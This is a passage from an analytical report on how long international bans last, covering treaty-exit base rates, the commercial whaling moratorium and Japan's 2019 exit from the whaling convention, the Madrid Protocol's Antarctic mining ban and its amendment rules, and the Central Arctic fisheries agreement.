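The findings on notice periods that Helfer reports from Koremenos and Nau concern how negotiators write exit clauses, not how often states use them. If negotiators do give the riskiest treaties the longest notice periods, a simple comparison of exit rates could suggest that long notice leads to more exits even if it prevents some.

### Treaties that ask little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with most treaties because those treaties ask them to do roughly what they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states comply with most treaties even though nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. A deep treaty, which demands a large change in behavior, creates a stronger temptation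 to defect and so needs stronger enforcement. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence of how states would treat deep ones.

By the same reasoning, the average exit rate across all treaties can make costly treaties look safer than they are. Suppose that 90 of 100 treaties ask for almost nothing and have a 0.1% chance each year of losing a member, while the other ten are costly and have a 3% chance. After 30 years, about 9% of all the treaties would have lost a member, compared with about 60% of the costly ones.

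Some of the findings above fit this account. Bang-Jensen found that states are more likely to leave treaties that set precise rules or delegate powers to an outside body, and such treaties are harder to ignore. Budlong's long-lived agreements without verification also fit. The low exit rate from security treaties could mean that states take their security commitments seriously, or that many of these treaties require little of them.

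Other evidence fits the argument less well. Lippert found that delegation was associated with success among rivals, although he measured results, not whether states left. Schmidt describes a stronger version of the argument, in which treaties merely reflect their members' power and interests. If so, leaving a treaty should have no effect of its own, yet fellow members became less willing to ratify agreements with states that left. Even so, a treaty can matter to its members and still demand much less than a ban on a decisive weapon would.

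Selection also occurs before a treaty takes effect. Of Kreps's 48 agreements, 19 never entered into force, so their durability is unknown, and the rest had at least enough support to get that far. By Lippert's classification, European states made 29 of 37 agreements during periods of optimism about the international order, which cover only about a third of the years since 1919. The good relations that produced such agreements may also explain part of their durability. A ban that rivals concluded out of fear in a hostile period would have fewer precedents.

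There could also be a bias in the other direction. If states accept a burdensome ban only when they think the danger is severe, they may have stronger reasons to keep it than to keep an ordinary treaty. None of the datasets measures how much danger governments saw in the restricted activity.

### A base rate for costly bans among rivals

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases. Helfer's figure of 3.5% is a poor base rate for a burdensome ban among rivals, because most of his treaties were probably neither burdensome nor between rivals. The figure also counts every treaty that has lost at least one member. Most multilateral treaties survive such a loss, but an arms limit may collapse if a major power leaves.

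The rate at which individual members leave understates the risk to a treaty that depends on several of them. If an agreement needs five states, and each independently has the 4.8% chance of leaving implied by Helfer's totals, the chance that at least one leaves is about 22%. With Schmidt's rate, it is about 4%. Both estimates use rates for treaties in general and assume that states decide independently, although rivals' decisions to leave are not independent.

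The closest cases are the six great-power agreements in Lippert's list. Measured from signature until they stopped constraining their main parties, Washington lasted about 14 years, London 1930 six, the Anglo-German agreement four, London 1936 three, the INF Treaty 32, and the CFE Treaty 17 if it ended when Russia suspended it in 2007. That is six endings in a combined 76 years, or about 8% a year. If the CFE Treaty instead ended in 2023, when Russia left and the NATO members suspended it, the rate is between 6% and 7%. At these rates, an agreement has an even chance of ending within eight to ten years. Adding the ABM Treaty, which lasted 30 years, and New START, which lasted about 16, would bring the rate to between 6% and 7%, or just under 6% with the later CFE date.

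This estimate is rough. The four naval agreements involved many of the same governments and all ended within a few years of one another as war approached, so they are not four independent cases. The estimate also treats every ending alike, including when one naval treaty replaced another and when New START expired on schedule. Nearly all the agreements capped or reduced weapons the parties already had, and only the INF Treaty abolished a whole class of them.

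Universal bans may not follow the same pattern as limits between rivals. Lippert regards limits between rivals as contracts, which a state can reasonably leave if the other side substantially violates them. Universal bans are meant to establish a norm, and leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention because another member had cheated would often be counterproductive. A ban that requires major sacrifices from rivals could have features of both, and no dataset contains enough such bans to show which features would matter more.

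## The commercial whaling moratorium

In 1982, governments agreed to suspend commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990. The suspension took effect in 1986 and is still in force forty years later. Norway, Iceland and Japan nevertheless hunt whales commercially, each by a different legal route.

### The convention and the 1982 vote

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) aimed to ensure the "proper conservation of whale stocks" and thereby the "orderly development of the whaling industry". Its members sit on the International Whaling Commission, which can amend the working rules, set out in an annex called the Schedule, by three-quarters of the votes cast. A government that objects to an amendment within 90 days is not bound by it. Non-binding resolutions need only a simple majority.

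The Commission protected whales poorly in its early decades. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018), whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, and nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s. In the mid-1970s the Commission began to set limits based on how depleted each stock was. This required figures for each stock's size and growth, which scientists could rarely supply with confidence and argued over every year. A complete pause therefore appealed both to governments that thought the figures too uncertain to set any safe limit and to those that wanted whaling to end for good.

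In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year pause in commercial whaling, but the International Whaling Commission voted it down. The Commission grew from about 15 members that year to nearly 40 a decade later, and many of the new members did no whaling. The California Coastal Commission (2010), a state agency, credits public outrage in the 1970s with eventually producing enough votes for a moratorium. In 1982, 25 members voted for one, seven voted against and five abstained. It needed three-quarters of the 32 votes cast, or 24, to pass.

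### A review date without a test

The moratorium is paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* set the commercial catch limit for every stock at zero from the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season along the coasts, "and thereafter". The Commission was to keep this provision under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it was to make a comprehensive assessment of the provision's effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch ...".

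Because of the word "thereafter", the limit stays at zero until the Commission votes for another number. The paragraph required only an assessment and a discussion by 1990. It has no sunset clause and no relaxation condition, such as a stock size or scientific finding that would oblige members to raise the limit. It also covers every stock, so even a healthy one stays closed unless three-quarters of those voting agree to reopen it.

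The deadline passed without a change to the zero catch limits, and the moratorium continued without anyone having to win a vote to keep it. The International Whaling Commission's *Circular Communication to Commissioners and Contracting Governments* (1990) lists the amendments members made at that July's meeting, the first of which extends the dates in the Schedule's tables by a year. The 1998 *Amendments to the Schedule* attribute a similar change to the meeting having left the zero limits unmodified.

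For a time it looked as though members would lift the moratorium. In July 1992 they agreed in Glasgow on a compromise that kept the ban until their next meeting but seemed to bring a return to whaling closer. The Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) predicted that any renewed hunting would probably begin with minke whales in the North Atlantic and the Antarctic. The compromise depended on a new method of setting catch limits that the Commission's scientists had nearly finished.

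### The Revised Management Procedure

The scientists designed this method, the Revised Management Procedure, to work with poor data. It requires a record of past catches from a stock and survey estimates of the stock's current size, with their margins of error.

The procedure fits a simple model of population growth to these data. It considers many combinations of three unknowns: the current population P, the ratio D of that population to its size before whaling, and a productivity parameter μ. It gives more weight to combinations that match the surveys. If D is above 0.54, the catch limit for a given combination is:

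3μ(D − 0.54)P

Otherwise the limit is zero. The procedure then sets a limit somewhat below the middle of the weighted results, so poorer data generally lead to a smaller catch.

Suppose a stock numbered 62,500 before whaling and now numbers 50,000, so that D is 0.8, and suppose μ is 0.02. The limit is then 780 whales a year. If the stock now numbered 37,500, a quarter fewer, D would be 0.6 and the limit would be 135, a drop of more than four-fifths. At 33,750 or below, the limit would be zero.

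The scientists tested the procedure by simulating a century of whaling with problems such as biased surveys, under-reported past catches and wrongly drawn boundaries between stocks. The rules also reduce the limit if whalers stop paying for surveys. For example, in its *Correction to newly published minke whale advice*, Iceland's marine institute lowered its advised 2026 limit for one coastal area from 168 minke whales to 134 because it had forgotten the 20% cut required when no new counts are available.

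The Commission's Scientific Committee chose the core formula in 1991 and had essentially finished the procedure by 1993. When the Commission declined to adopt it that year, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission endorsed the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit. Members first wanted a Revised Management Scheme, a set of rules on inspection and observation to ensure that whalers kept to their limits.

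Members had good reason to want inspection. In the early 1990s, Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had falsified their reports for decades and concealed well over 100,000 kills. Even a sound formula for setting catch limits would have been of little use with false catch figures. But members could not agree on how strict the inspection should be or who would pay for it, and many would not promise that agreement on a scheme would end the moratorium. The International Whaling Commission (2000) reported that members were still to send written comments on Japan's draft chapter on inspection. By 2007 the Commission recognized that the talks had reached an impasse.

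Opponents of whaling could keep the moratorium without rejecting the scientists' work, by endorsing the formula and then declining to vote for the next step. Some of them would probably have withheld their votes whatever the inspection rules were.

A last serious attempt at compromise failed in 2010. The Commission's chair and vice-chair wrote the proposal (International Whaling Commission, 2010) after a group of members had tried for months to reach full agreement. It would have kept the moratorium but allowed the three whaling states capped catches for ten years under the Commission's supervision. Japan had agreed to cut its Antarctic quota from 935 whales in 2010 to 200 in 2020. Japan said the main obstacle was the demand that it set an end date for its Antarctic hunt.

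### Objections, research permits and re-entry

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to paragraph 10(e) in time, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule*. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Norway and Russia, which continued the Soviet membership, have kept theirs, so the moratorium has never bound either of them. Norway nevertheless stopped hunting minke whales commercially in 1988 because of strong international criticism, as High North News recounts. It resumed in 1993, but Russia has not resumed commercial whaling.

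Japan withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988, under American pressure. A US law of 1979 required the government to cut a country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half if it found that the country was undermining the Commission's work. An older law allowed the president to ban imports of fish products from such a country. In 1984 the United States agreed not to use these measures if Japan gave up its objection and ended commercial whaling by 1988. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required the government to penalize Japan, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1986 by five votes to four.

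Japan then turned to Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government issue permits to kill as many whales as it sees fit for scientific research, regardless of the Schedule. Whalers must process the carcasses as far as is practical, so Japan could sell the meat. Its first Antarctic research programme began in the 1987–88 season, as its commercial hunt was ending.

Australia challenged Japan's second Antarctic programme before the International Court of Justice in 2010. The programme aimed to take about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. The Court asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims. It did not consider whether whaling was acceptable or what Japan's true motives were.

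In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits for its Antarctic whaling programme were not for purposes of scientific research. The judges accepted that some of the programme's activities could broadly count as research. But Japan had given little thought to non-lethal methods, had not justified its sample sizes and had published few results. It had also caught far fewer whales than it claimed to need, without revising its aims. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under that programme.

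The judgment stopped one programme but left Article VIII intact. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, then started a smaller programme there in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year. It also excluded disputes over living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so Australia could not easily have brought the same case again.

Iceland voted against the moratorium in 1982 but did not object in time, so it was bound by it. It left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept paragraph 10(e). Leaving and rejoining gave Iceland the exemption it had failed to claim twenty years earlier. The Commission had rejected the reservation in 2001 but accepted it in October 2002 by 19 votes to 18, with Iceland voting. Iceland had promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, and resumed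 it that year.

Any other member could try the same manoeuvre, but the Commission would have to accept its reservation when it returned, and the member would have no vote on the Schedule in the meantime.

### The 2018 vote and Japan's exit

Japan made its last attempt to change the rules from within at the Commission's September 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil. It proposed a new committee to suggest commercial catch limits for stocks the Scientific Committee considered healthy. It also proposed lowering the vote needed to amend the Schedule from three-quarters to a simple majority. India suggested two-thirds as a compromise.

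The package received 27 votes, with 41 against and two abstentions. It needed 51 of the 68 votes cast, so it fell 24 short. Its opponents had more than twice the 18 votes needed to block it. It would also have failed under the simple-majority rule that Japan was proposing.

At that meeting, other members used the same threshold to block a South Atlantic whale sanctuary that conservationists wanted. The proposal received 39 votes to 25 but needed 48. Members did approve new quotas, by 58 votes to 7, for aboriginal subsistence whaling, which native communities in places such as Alaska and Greenland carry out for food and cultural reasons. A change can therefore pass under the three-quarters rule when the two main camps agree on it.

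In December 2018, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) announced that Japan would leave the convention. A member may leave on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January, so Japan left about six months later. It resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019 in its territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

Japan also ended its Antarctic whaling. By leaving the convention, it gave up the right to issue research permits under Article VIII, its legal basis for hunting there. The *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) confirms that Japan ended both its lethal research programmes and says that it would calculate catch limits with the Revised Management Procedure. Before leaving, Japan planned to kill 637 whales a year for research, 333 in the Antarctic and 304 in the North Pacific. Its commercial limit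 for the second half of 2019 was 227. For 2026 it authorized up to 412, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026).

Japan's exit, the most prominent in the convention's history, was followed by a smaller Japanese hunt and an end to its whaling in the Antarctic, where other members had objected to it most. But Japan's annual limit has grown since then, and other governments can no longer vote on it. In 2019 Japan said it would hunt only minke, Bryde's and sei whales, because the Scientific Committee had assessed them as abundant. It added fin whales in 2024.

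### Whaling policy in 2025 and 2026

The Commission's 2026 meeting in Hobart, Australia, left the moratorium unchanged. Antigua and Barbuda, Palau, St. Kitts and Nevis, St. Lucia and Togo proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that might have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). *IWC70*, a statement by the conservation group OceanCare, attributes the withdrawal to massive opposition from other members. Antigua and Barbuda had also proposed a measure against the moratorium at the previous meeting in Lima, and promised to raise the matter again in 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru*.

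The proposal for a South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again. It had fallen one vote short in 2024, according to *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026* (Kämmerer, 2026), written for the German campaign group Pro Wildlife. In Hobart it fell four votes short, according to participants' accounts in taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger*. Greenpeace noted that two important supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, had not attended.

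Norway still insists that states should in principle be able to use whales, but its whalers catch far fewer than their quota allows. They took 415 minke whales in 2024, when the quota was 1,157, and 429 in 2025. According to Oceanographic Magazine's *NGOs condemn Norway’s increased 2026 whaling quota*, Norway nevertheless raised its quota for 2026 to the highest level in years. Its Institute of Marine Research had advised catching at most 1,388 minke whales in the main hunting area and another 253 around Jan Mayen.

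AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reports that Iceland's government will submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling. The country has one active whaling company, Hvalur, which hunts fin whales. Hvalur's head, Loftsson, points out in The Straits Times' *Iceland's last whaling company shrugs off threat of permanent ban* that earlier bills failed. By mid-September 2026, Hvalur had caught 85 fin whales from a quota of 150. In a poll reported that June, 41% of Icelanders opposed whaling and a third supported it.

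Iceland's quota matches the limit that its marine institute calculated using the Revised Management Procedure (*Whaling advice in 2026*). Whaling states therefore use the Commission's formula, which the Commission itself does not use. They apply it without the international inspection meant to accompany it, and they choose their own settings. Norway, for example, uses a less cautious version than the Commission endorsed.

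### Why the moratorium has lasted

The three-quarters rule, the most obvious explanation, did not decide the 2018 vote, because Japan lacked even a simple majority. It may have mattered more in 2006, when the Commission declared, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. A simple-majority rule could have endangered the ban that year. But members at the same meeting rejected Japan's request to let coastal communities take 150 minke whales, so some who endorsed whaling in general may not have voted for actual catches.

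The open-ended wording of paragraph 10(e) probably protected the ban more than the voting threshold did. If the zero limit had expired unless renewed by a three-quarters vote, and members had voted as they did on Japan's package in 2018, supporters of the moratorium would have had 41 of the 68 votes, ten short of the 51 needed. The ban would have lapsed even though a clear majority wanted to keep it. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* reports that members backed the moratorium in a 2024 resolution by 37 votes to 12. With 49 votes cast, a renewal would have needed exactly 37.

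Many governments want to keep the ban because they now oppose commercial whaling itself, whatever the state of the stocks. Australia told the 2018 meeting that it opposed commercial whaling. In Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission* (2026), a British minister calls the practice unnecessarily cruel, an objection that does not depend on whale numbers. The governments' response to the Revised Management Procedure also supports this explanation. If they had objected only to the lack of a safe way to set catch limits, the procedure should have persuaded more of them to support lifting the ban.

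They do not object to all killing of whales, as the large vote for subsistence hunting shows. Some opponents of Japan's package also based their case on whale numbers rather than principle. The European Union cited unresolved differences over how many Antarctic minke whales there were, and Costa Rica argued that many species had barely recovered.

Both camps have tried to influence who votes, so the tallies are an imperfect measure of opinion. Conservation groups say Japan has built an alliance of African and Caribbean states that represents its interests in the Commission. Whaling supporters accused conservationists of recruiting members before the 1982 vote. Unpaid fees also affect the results. At the start of the 2018 meeting, 16 members had lost their voting rights because of them.

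Falling demand helps explain why so few states have tried to escape the moratorium. WAMC puts Japan's consumption of whale meat at about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s and roughly 5,000 tons now. Only 1% to 2% of Norwegians eat it regularly. Hvalur did not hunt in 2024 or 2025, and in 2025 it blamed poor prices in Japan, its main export market. Russia has been free to hunt commercially throughout the moratorium but has not. If whale meat had remained a major source of food or income, more governments would probably have kept an objection or left.

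But low demand does not explain why the moratorium itself remains in force. Low demand makes lifting the ban less dangerous for whales and less valuable to whalers, and Japan campaigned against the moratorium for thirty years while its own market was shrinking. The moratorium may also have caused some of the decline in demand by keeping whale meat scarce, so that younger people grew up without it. However, Japanese consumption had already begun to fall before 1986, as other meat became cheaper and whales became harder to find.

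American pressure had its greatest effect in the 1980s, when Japan still depended on access to fishing grounds that the United States controlled. The threat to withdraw that access became much weaker as the United States reserved those grounds for its own fleet. The United States formally found that Norway (in 1993) and Iceland (in 2011) were undermining the Commission's work, but it imposed no trade sanctions on either. Pressure can thus explain why Japan accepted the moratorium in its first years, and perhaps why Norway paused, but not why most members still supported the ban decades later.

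The evidence best fits a combination of these causes. Changed values gave the moratorium lasting majority support, and because its wording was open-ended, supporters never needed a three-quarters majority to keep it in place. Demand was weak, so nearly all other states gave up little by complying. The moratorium is therefore a poor guide to how long states would accept a ban on something many of them badly wanted.

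### The complaint of broken faith

Whaling governments say the other members broke a bargain. In its exit statement, Japan complained that the Commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, despite its legal obligation to do so "by 1990 at the latest". It also said that members concerned only with protecting whales were ignoring the convention's other purpose, developing the whaling industry. Norway made a similar argument in 2018. Liberia called the moratorium temporary and said members had shown "blind adherence" to it.

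Opponents of whaling reply that the Commission did what paragraph 10(e) requires. It assessed stocks, endorsed a method for setting limits and voted on proposals to allow whaling again. New Zealand told the 2018 meeting that the Commission had set catch limits, which were zero. The convention allows members to amend the Schedule according to what they think conservation requires, and it does not oblige them to approve commercial hunting once a stock recovers.

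The conservation side has the better reading of the text, which requires members only to consider a change. But the whaling states were right that the grounds for the pause had shifted. In 1982, members justified it largely by scientific uncertainty. Once scientists had reduced that uncertainty, members asked for an inspection scheme, and many of them would have opposed whaling even with full inspection. A state such as Japan, which gave up its objection expecting a review based on science, could reasonably feel misled.

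The complaint is weaker for depleted stocks. Some whale populations have recovered well, while others remain far below their former size, yet the same catch limit of zero applies to all of them. At the 2018 meeting, Grenada suggested applying a moratorium only to depleted stocks. Such a rule would have let the Commission reopen hunting gradually as the evidence for each stock improved. It would not have satisfied governments that object to the killing itself, and the moratorium's sponsors in 1982 had only one vote to spare.

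## The Antarctic mining ban and other bans made before the activity pays

Governments agreed in 1991 to ban mining in Antarctica, before it could be profitable, and the ban took effect in January 1998. Nobody has ever mined there commercially, so unlike the whaling moratorium, the ban closed no existing industry. It has no end date, and lifting it would be harder than winning the three-quarters vote needed to reopen whaling.

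### How a mining treaty became a mining ban

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, mainly science. Seven states claim parts of it, and the treaty freezes those claims without recognising or rejecting them. Mining would strain this arrangement because someone would need the authority to grant licences. The consultative parties, the states that do substantial research in Antarctica, make the decisions under the treaty and have refrained from mineral activity since 1977.

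The Antarctic Treaty countries at first planned to regulate mining, not forbid it. In twelve sessions between 1982 and 1988 they negotiated the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which was based on the assumption that some mining might be compatible with protecting the environment. According to the Australian Antarctic Program, Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced in May 1989 that Australia would not sign the convention and would seek a ban instead. France's prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him that August. Environmental groups had by then campaigned for years for a "World Park Antarctica", according to MercoPress (2016). The convention could not enter into force without the countries that claim territory in Antarctica. Australia and France are both claimants, so their refusal was enough to stop it.

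Governments then negotiated a ban in just under a year, in four sessions in Chile and Madrid. On 4 October 1991 they adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol. It entered into force on 14 January 1998, after all 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it.

The United States would accept an indefinite ban but not a permanent one, in case it someday needed Antarctic minerals. A congressional committee reported in 1992 that the United States had made a withdrawal clause a condition of signing. *Helsinki Explained* (2023), from the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, quotes the committee and adds that the chief American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, thought future generations deserved the right to decide. The exit clause worked as insurance, bringing in a state that would otherwise have stayed out.

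### The rules for lifting the ban

Article 7 of the Protocol is a single sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." The Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces Article 25, which sets out how the parties can change this ban.

The consultative parties can amend the Protocol at any time if they all agree and then ratify the change. Until 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol entered into force, this is the only way to amend it, so a single consultative party can keep the ban in place.

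After that date, any one consultative party can request a conference to review how the Protocol is working, and the parties must hold it as soon as practicable. The conference can adopt an amendment without unanimity if a majority of all the parties to the Protocol support it, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The Protocol had 42 parties in 2023, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023). With that membership, adoption would take 22 votes, at least 20 of them from the original 26 states, so any seven of those states could block an amendment.

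An adopted amendment enters into force only after three-quarters of the current consultative parties ratify it, including all of the original 26. Each of the 26 can therefore block it at this stage, but the three newer parties cannot, because the 26 already make up more than three-quarters of the total of 29.

Whichever route the parties take, the ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force. The regime must include an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and it must safeguard the interests of states on every side of the sovereignty question. If a review conference proposes to change Article 7, the amendment must contain such a regime. This condition for relaxing the ban requires governments to agree on rules, but it doesn't require evidence that mining has become safe. It is still hard to meet, since the last attempt to write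 such rules took six years and failed.

If an adopted change to Article 7 has not entered into force within three years, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. The United States wanted this clause, but a state can use it only after a review conference has voted for mining rules. Even if a conference did so on the first possible day, no state could leave this way before January 2053. The Protocol gives no other right to withdraw, so a state that wanted to leave sooner would need the consent of all parties or a ground in general treaty law. The Protocol also forbids reservations, so a state cannot use one to escape the ban, as Iceland did with the whaling moratorium.

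The three-year limit makes the veto at the ratification stage much less valuable, because an amendment on mining could easily miss the deadline if parliaments were slow, even if no government opposed it. The same 26 states took more than six years to ratify the Protocol. Governments agreed an annex on liability for environmental emergencies in 2005, and it is still not in force. According to *第47回南極条約協議国会議（ATCM47）概要*, the Japanese Ministry of the Environment's summary of the 2025 treaty meeting in Milan, governments there agreed to set a timetable by 2030 for resuming the liability talks. They have made much the same decision about every five years since 2005.

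A lone holdout could therefore keep the ban in law, but other states could leave it. States that want to preserve the ban would do better to block an amendment at the conference, because no state gains a right to leave if the amendment fails there. Japan complained that a minority could refuse forever to lift the whaling ban. The exit clause gives states a way out of that kind of deadlock, but only once a large majority of the original states favours mining.

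### The 2048 myth

The ban does not expire in 2048, though many people believe it does. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), by an alliance of environmental groups, traces the mistake to the fifty-year review clause. Article 7, which contains the ban, stays in force if no consultative party asks for a review conference, or if a conference is held but agrees on nothing. In 2023 the consultative parties adopted a resolution that commits them to dispelling the myth.

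Patrick Flamm and Alan Hemmings, writing for GIGA (2022), a German research institute, argue that the prospect of a review leaves a "twinkling green light" for future mining and already affects how states plan. They want governments to commit now never to extract Antarctic oil and gas, because burning them would worsen climate change. Such a commitment could remove the review conference and the exit clause, but that would undo the compromise that persuaded the United States to sign. The ban still would not be truly permanent, because the parties to a treaty can always agree to change it.

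### How far anyone has tested the ban

Flamm and Hemmings say Antarctic oil and gas remain untouched because extracting them would be uneconomic in such a remote and extreme place, and because governments worry about environmental damage and the unresolved territorial claims. The deposits may be very large, but global inventories of proven reserves exclude them. Flamm and Hemmings describe giving up an activity that has not yet begun as relatively easy and "low-cost".

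The ban's main test so far has been Russian seismic surveys, which use sound waves to map rock beneath the seabed. Geologists use the same methods for research, which Article 7 allows, and for prospecting, which it forbids. The Protocol defines neither term. The abandoned minerals convention contained detailed definitions, and Flamm and Hemmings assume that these still carry legal weight, although it never entered into force.

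The *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, a ship owned by a subsidiary of Rosgeo, Russia's state geological company, conducted the surveys. Daily Maverick's *The Empire strikes ice* (2025) says that Rosgeo has surveyed 4.5 million square kilometres of the Southern Ocean for oil and gas. Russia maintains that this is legitimate science, but the subsidiary's own records suggest another purpose. According to Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026), a 2019 meeting at its headquarters discussed assessing the "mineral resource potential" of Antarctica and its seas. Since 2018, the subsidiary's expedition diaries have mentioned the oil, gas or mineral potential of the part of Antarctica that no state claims nearly twenty times.

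In 2026 Russia reported to the other treaty parties that the ship had carried out seismic work off West Antarctica during the 2024–25 season. Tracking data for the same period placed it in the Baltic, and the Estonian Navy said in December 2025 that the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024. Daily Maverick infers that the ship broadcast false positions to hide illegal prospecting. The conflict between the report and the tracking data does not establish why the ship was there. The United States sanctioned the ship in February 2024, which gave its operators another reason to hide its movements, although the first misleading signal dates from a year earlier. The company's stated interest in oil and gas is better evidence of prospecting than the false positions are.

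Other governments have responded mildly. Hemmings, who helped negotiate the ban as part of New Zealand's delegation, said in Daily Maverick (2024) that Russian prospecting "has been going on for years". Klaus Dodds, a specialist in polar geopolitics, told a British parliamentary inquiry that the United Kingdom and its allies should demand that Russia reaffirm its commitment to the ban. In February 2026 Jim Risch, chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, called the surveys a treaty violation, which allAfrica's *US Senate Chair* describes as the first such public criticism from Washington.

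The *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* also provides for an arbitral tribunal, but no government is known to have brought a case against Russia there. A tribunal could apply the test the International Court of Justice used for Japan's research whaling and ask whether the surveys' design is reasonable in relation to their stated scientific aims. Governments may have held back because the surveys do little harm while extraction remains unprofitable. If so, their restraint is weak evidence of how they would respond to an oil well.

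Governments have meanwhile reaffirmed the ban several times. In 2016, on the Protocol's 25th anniversary, the consultative parties declared their "strong and unequivocal commitment" to it and passed a separate resolution in support. They reaffirmed it again in two documents at their 2023 meeting in Helsinki. The Helsinki Declaration is mainly about climate change, but its last point states that mineral activity, including fossil fuel extraction, remains prohibited and that the Protocol does not expire. The other document, the resolution on the 2048 myth, also recommends that governments declare the ban a matter of the highest priority.

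Russia and Ukraine both attended the 2023 meeting in Helsinki. Such meetings decide by consensus, so the ban kept its formal support while two consultative parties were at war, which is some evidence that it can survive political hostility. But the texts endorsing the ban are not binding, and Daily Maverick suggests that some states may simply not have objected. A government that hoped to mine in the 2050s would give up nothing by endorsing the ban in 2023.

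The most recent meeting took place in Hiroshima in May 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records a resolution urging governments to share more information about their activities and an American inspection of Russian, Chinese and other stations that January, but it does not mention mining. At the same meeting, China and Russia blocked special protection for emperor penguins, as The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) reports. The consensus rule that makes the ban hard to weaken also makes it hard to strengthen, for instance by defining prospecting in a way that Russia would dislike.

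### The Central Arctic fisheries agreement

In October 2018 nine states and the European Union signed the Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean, which entered into force in June 2021. The states were Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The agreement covers about 2.8 million square kilometres around the North Pole, beyond any country's 200-mile zone. Ice had kept fishing fleets out, and nobody knew whether the area would hold enough fish to be worth catching as the ice retreated.

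Parties may let their vessels fish there commercially only under the rules of a regional fisheries body or interim rules that they adopt together. They run a joint research programme and are to use its findings to consider whether the stocks could support sustainable fishing and whether to start negotiating a new body to manage it. Decisions on matters of substance need consensus. The plan from the start has been to lift the pause if there are enough fish, and the parties have undertaken to provide for an orderly transition to a system of management.

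The agreement runs for 16 years, until June 2037, and then continues for five years at a time unless a party formally objects. A single objection ends it for all ten parties. If each party had an independent 5% chance of objecting to the first extension, the agreement would have about a 40% chance of lapsing in 2037. A party can also withdraw on its own with six months' notice.

A party that wanted the fish for itself would usually do better to leave than to object. If it left, the others would remain bound, at least until they left too, whereas an objection would free every competing fleet at once. Objecting makes more sense for a state that thinks the agreement is useless or wants to bargain over what replaces it. The 40% may therefore overstate the chance of lapse, but none of this makes withdrawal less likely.

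If the parties cannot agree, the Madrid Protocol's ban on mining continues, but any one party can end the Arctic fishing pause at its next deadline. This makes the Arctic design less likely to leave an outdated restriction in place, though it could also let a needed one lapse before there is a body to manage fishing. The Arctic design suits a pause for research. The Madrid Protocol, by contrast, grew out of a judgement by Australia and France that mining was incompatible with protecting Antarctica, so its sponsors had little reason to make the ban easy to lift.

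### Why success so far is weak evidence

The Madrid Protocol has lasted more than 28 years without any known commercial extraction. That record would be better evidence that the treaty works if someone could have profited by breaking it. If extraction loses money, a state has no reason to cheat, even if it is impatient and inspections are poor, so its compliance doesn't show how well the treaty deters violations.

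Suppose a well-designed ban on an unprofitable activity had a 99% chance of lasting this long, and a badly designed one a 95% chance. A ban's survival would then add only about 4% to the odds that it was well designed. This is an especially clear case of the selection problem with undemanding treaties. The Arctic agreement is even less informative, because it has been in force for only five years and has not reached its first renewal.

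Higher prices, cheaper technology or retreating ice could make Antarctic mining more attractive, and membership might then matter more. In 2023, 14 of the 56 parties to the Antarctic Treaty had not joined the Protocol, and most of the world's states belonged to neither. A company could seek a license from a government outside the ban, though the claimant states and probably several major powers would oppose this.

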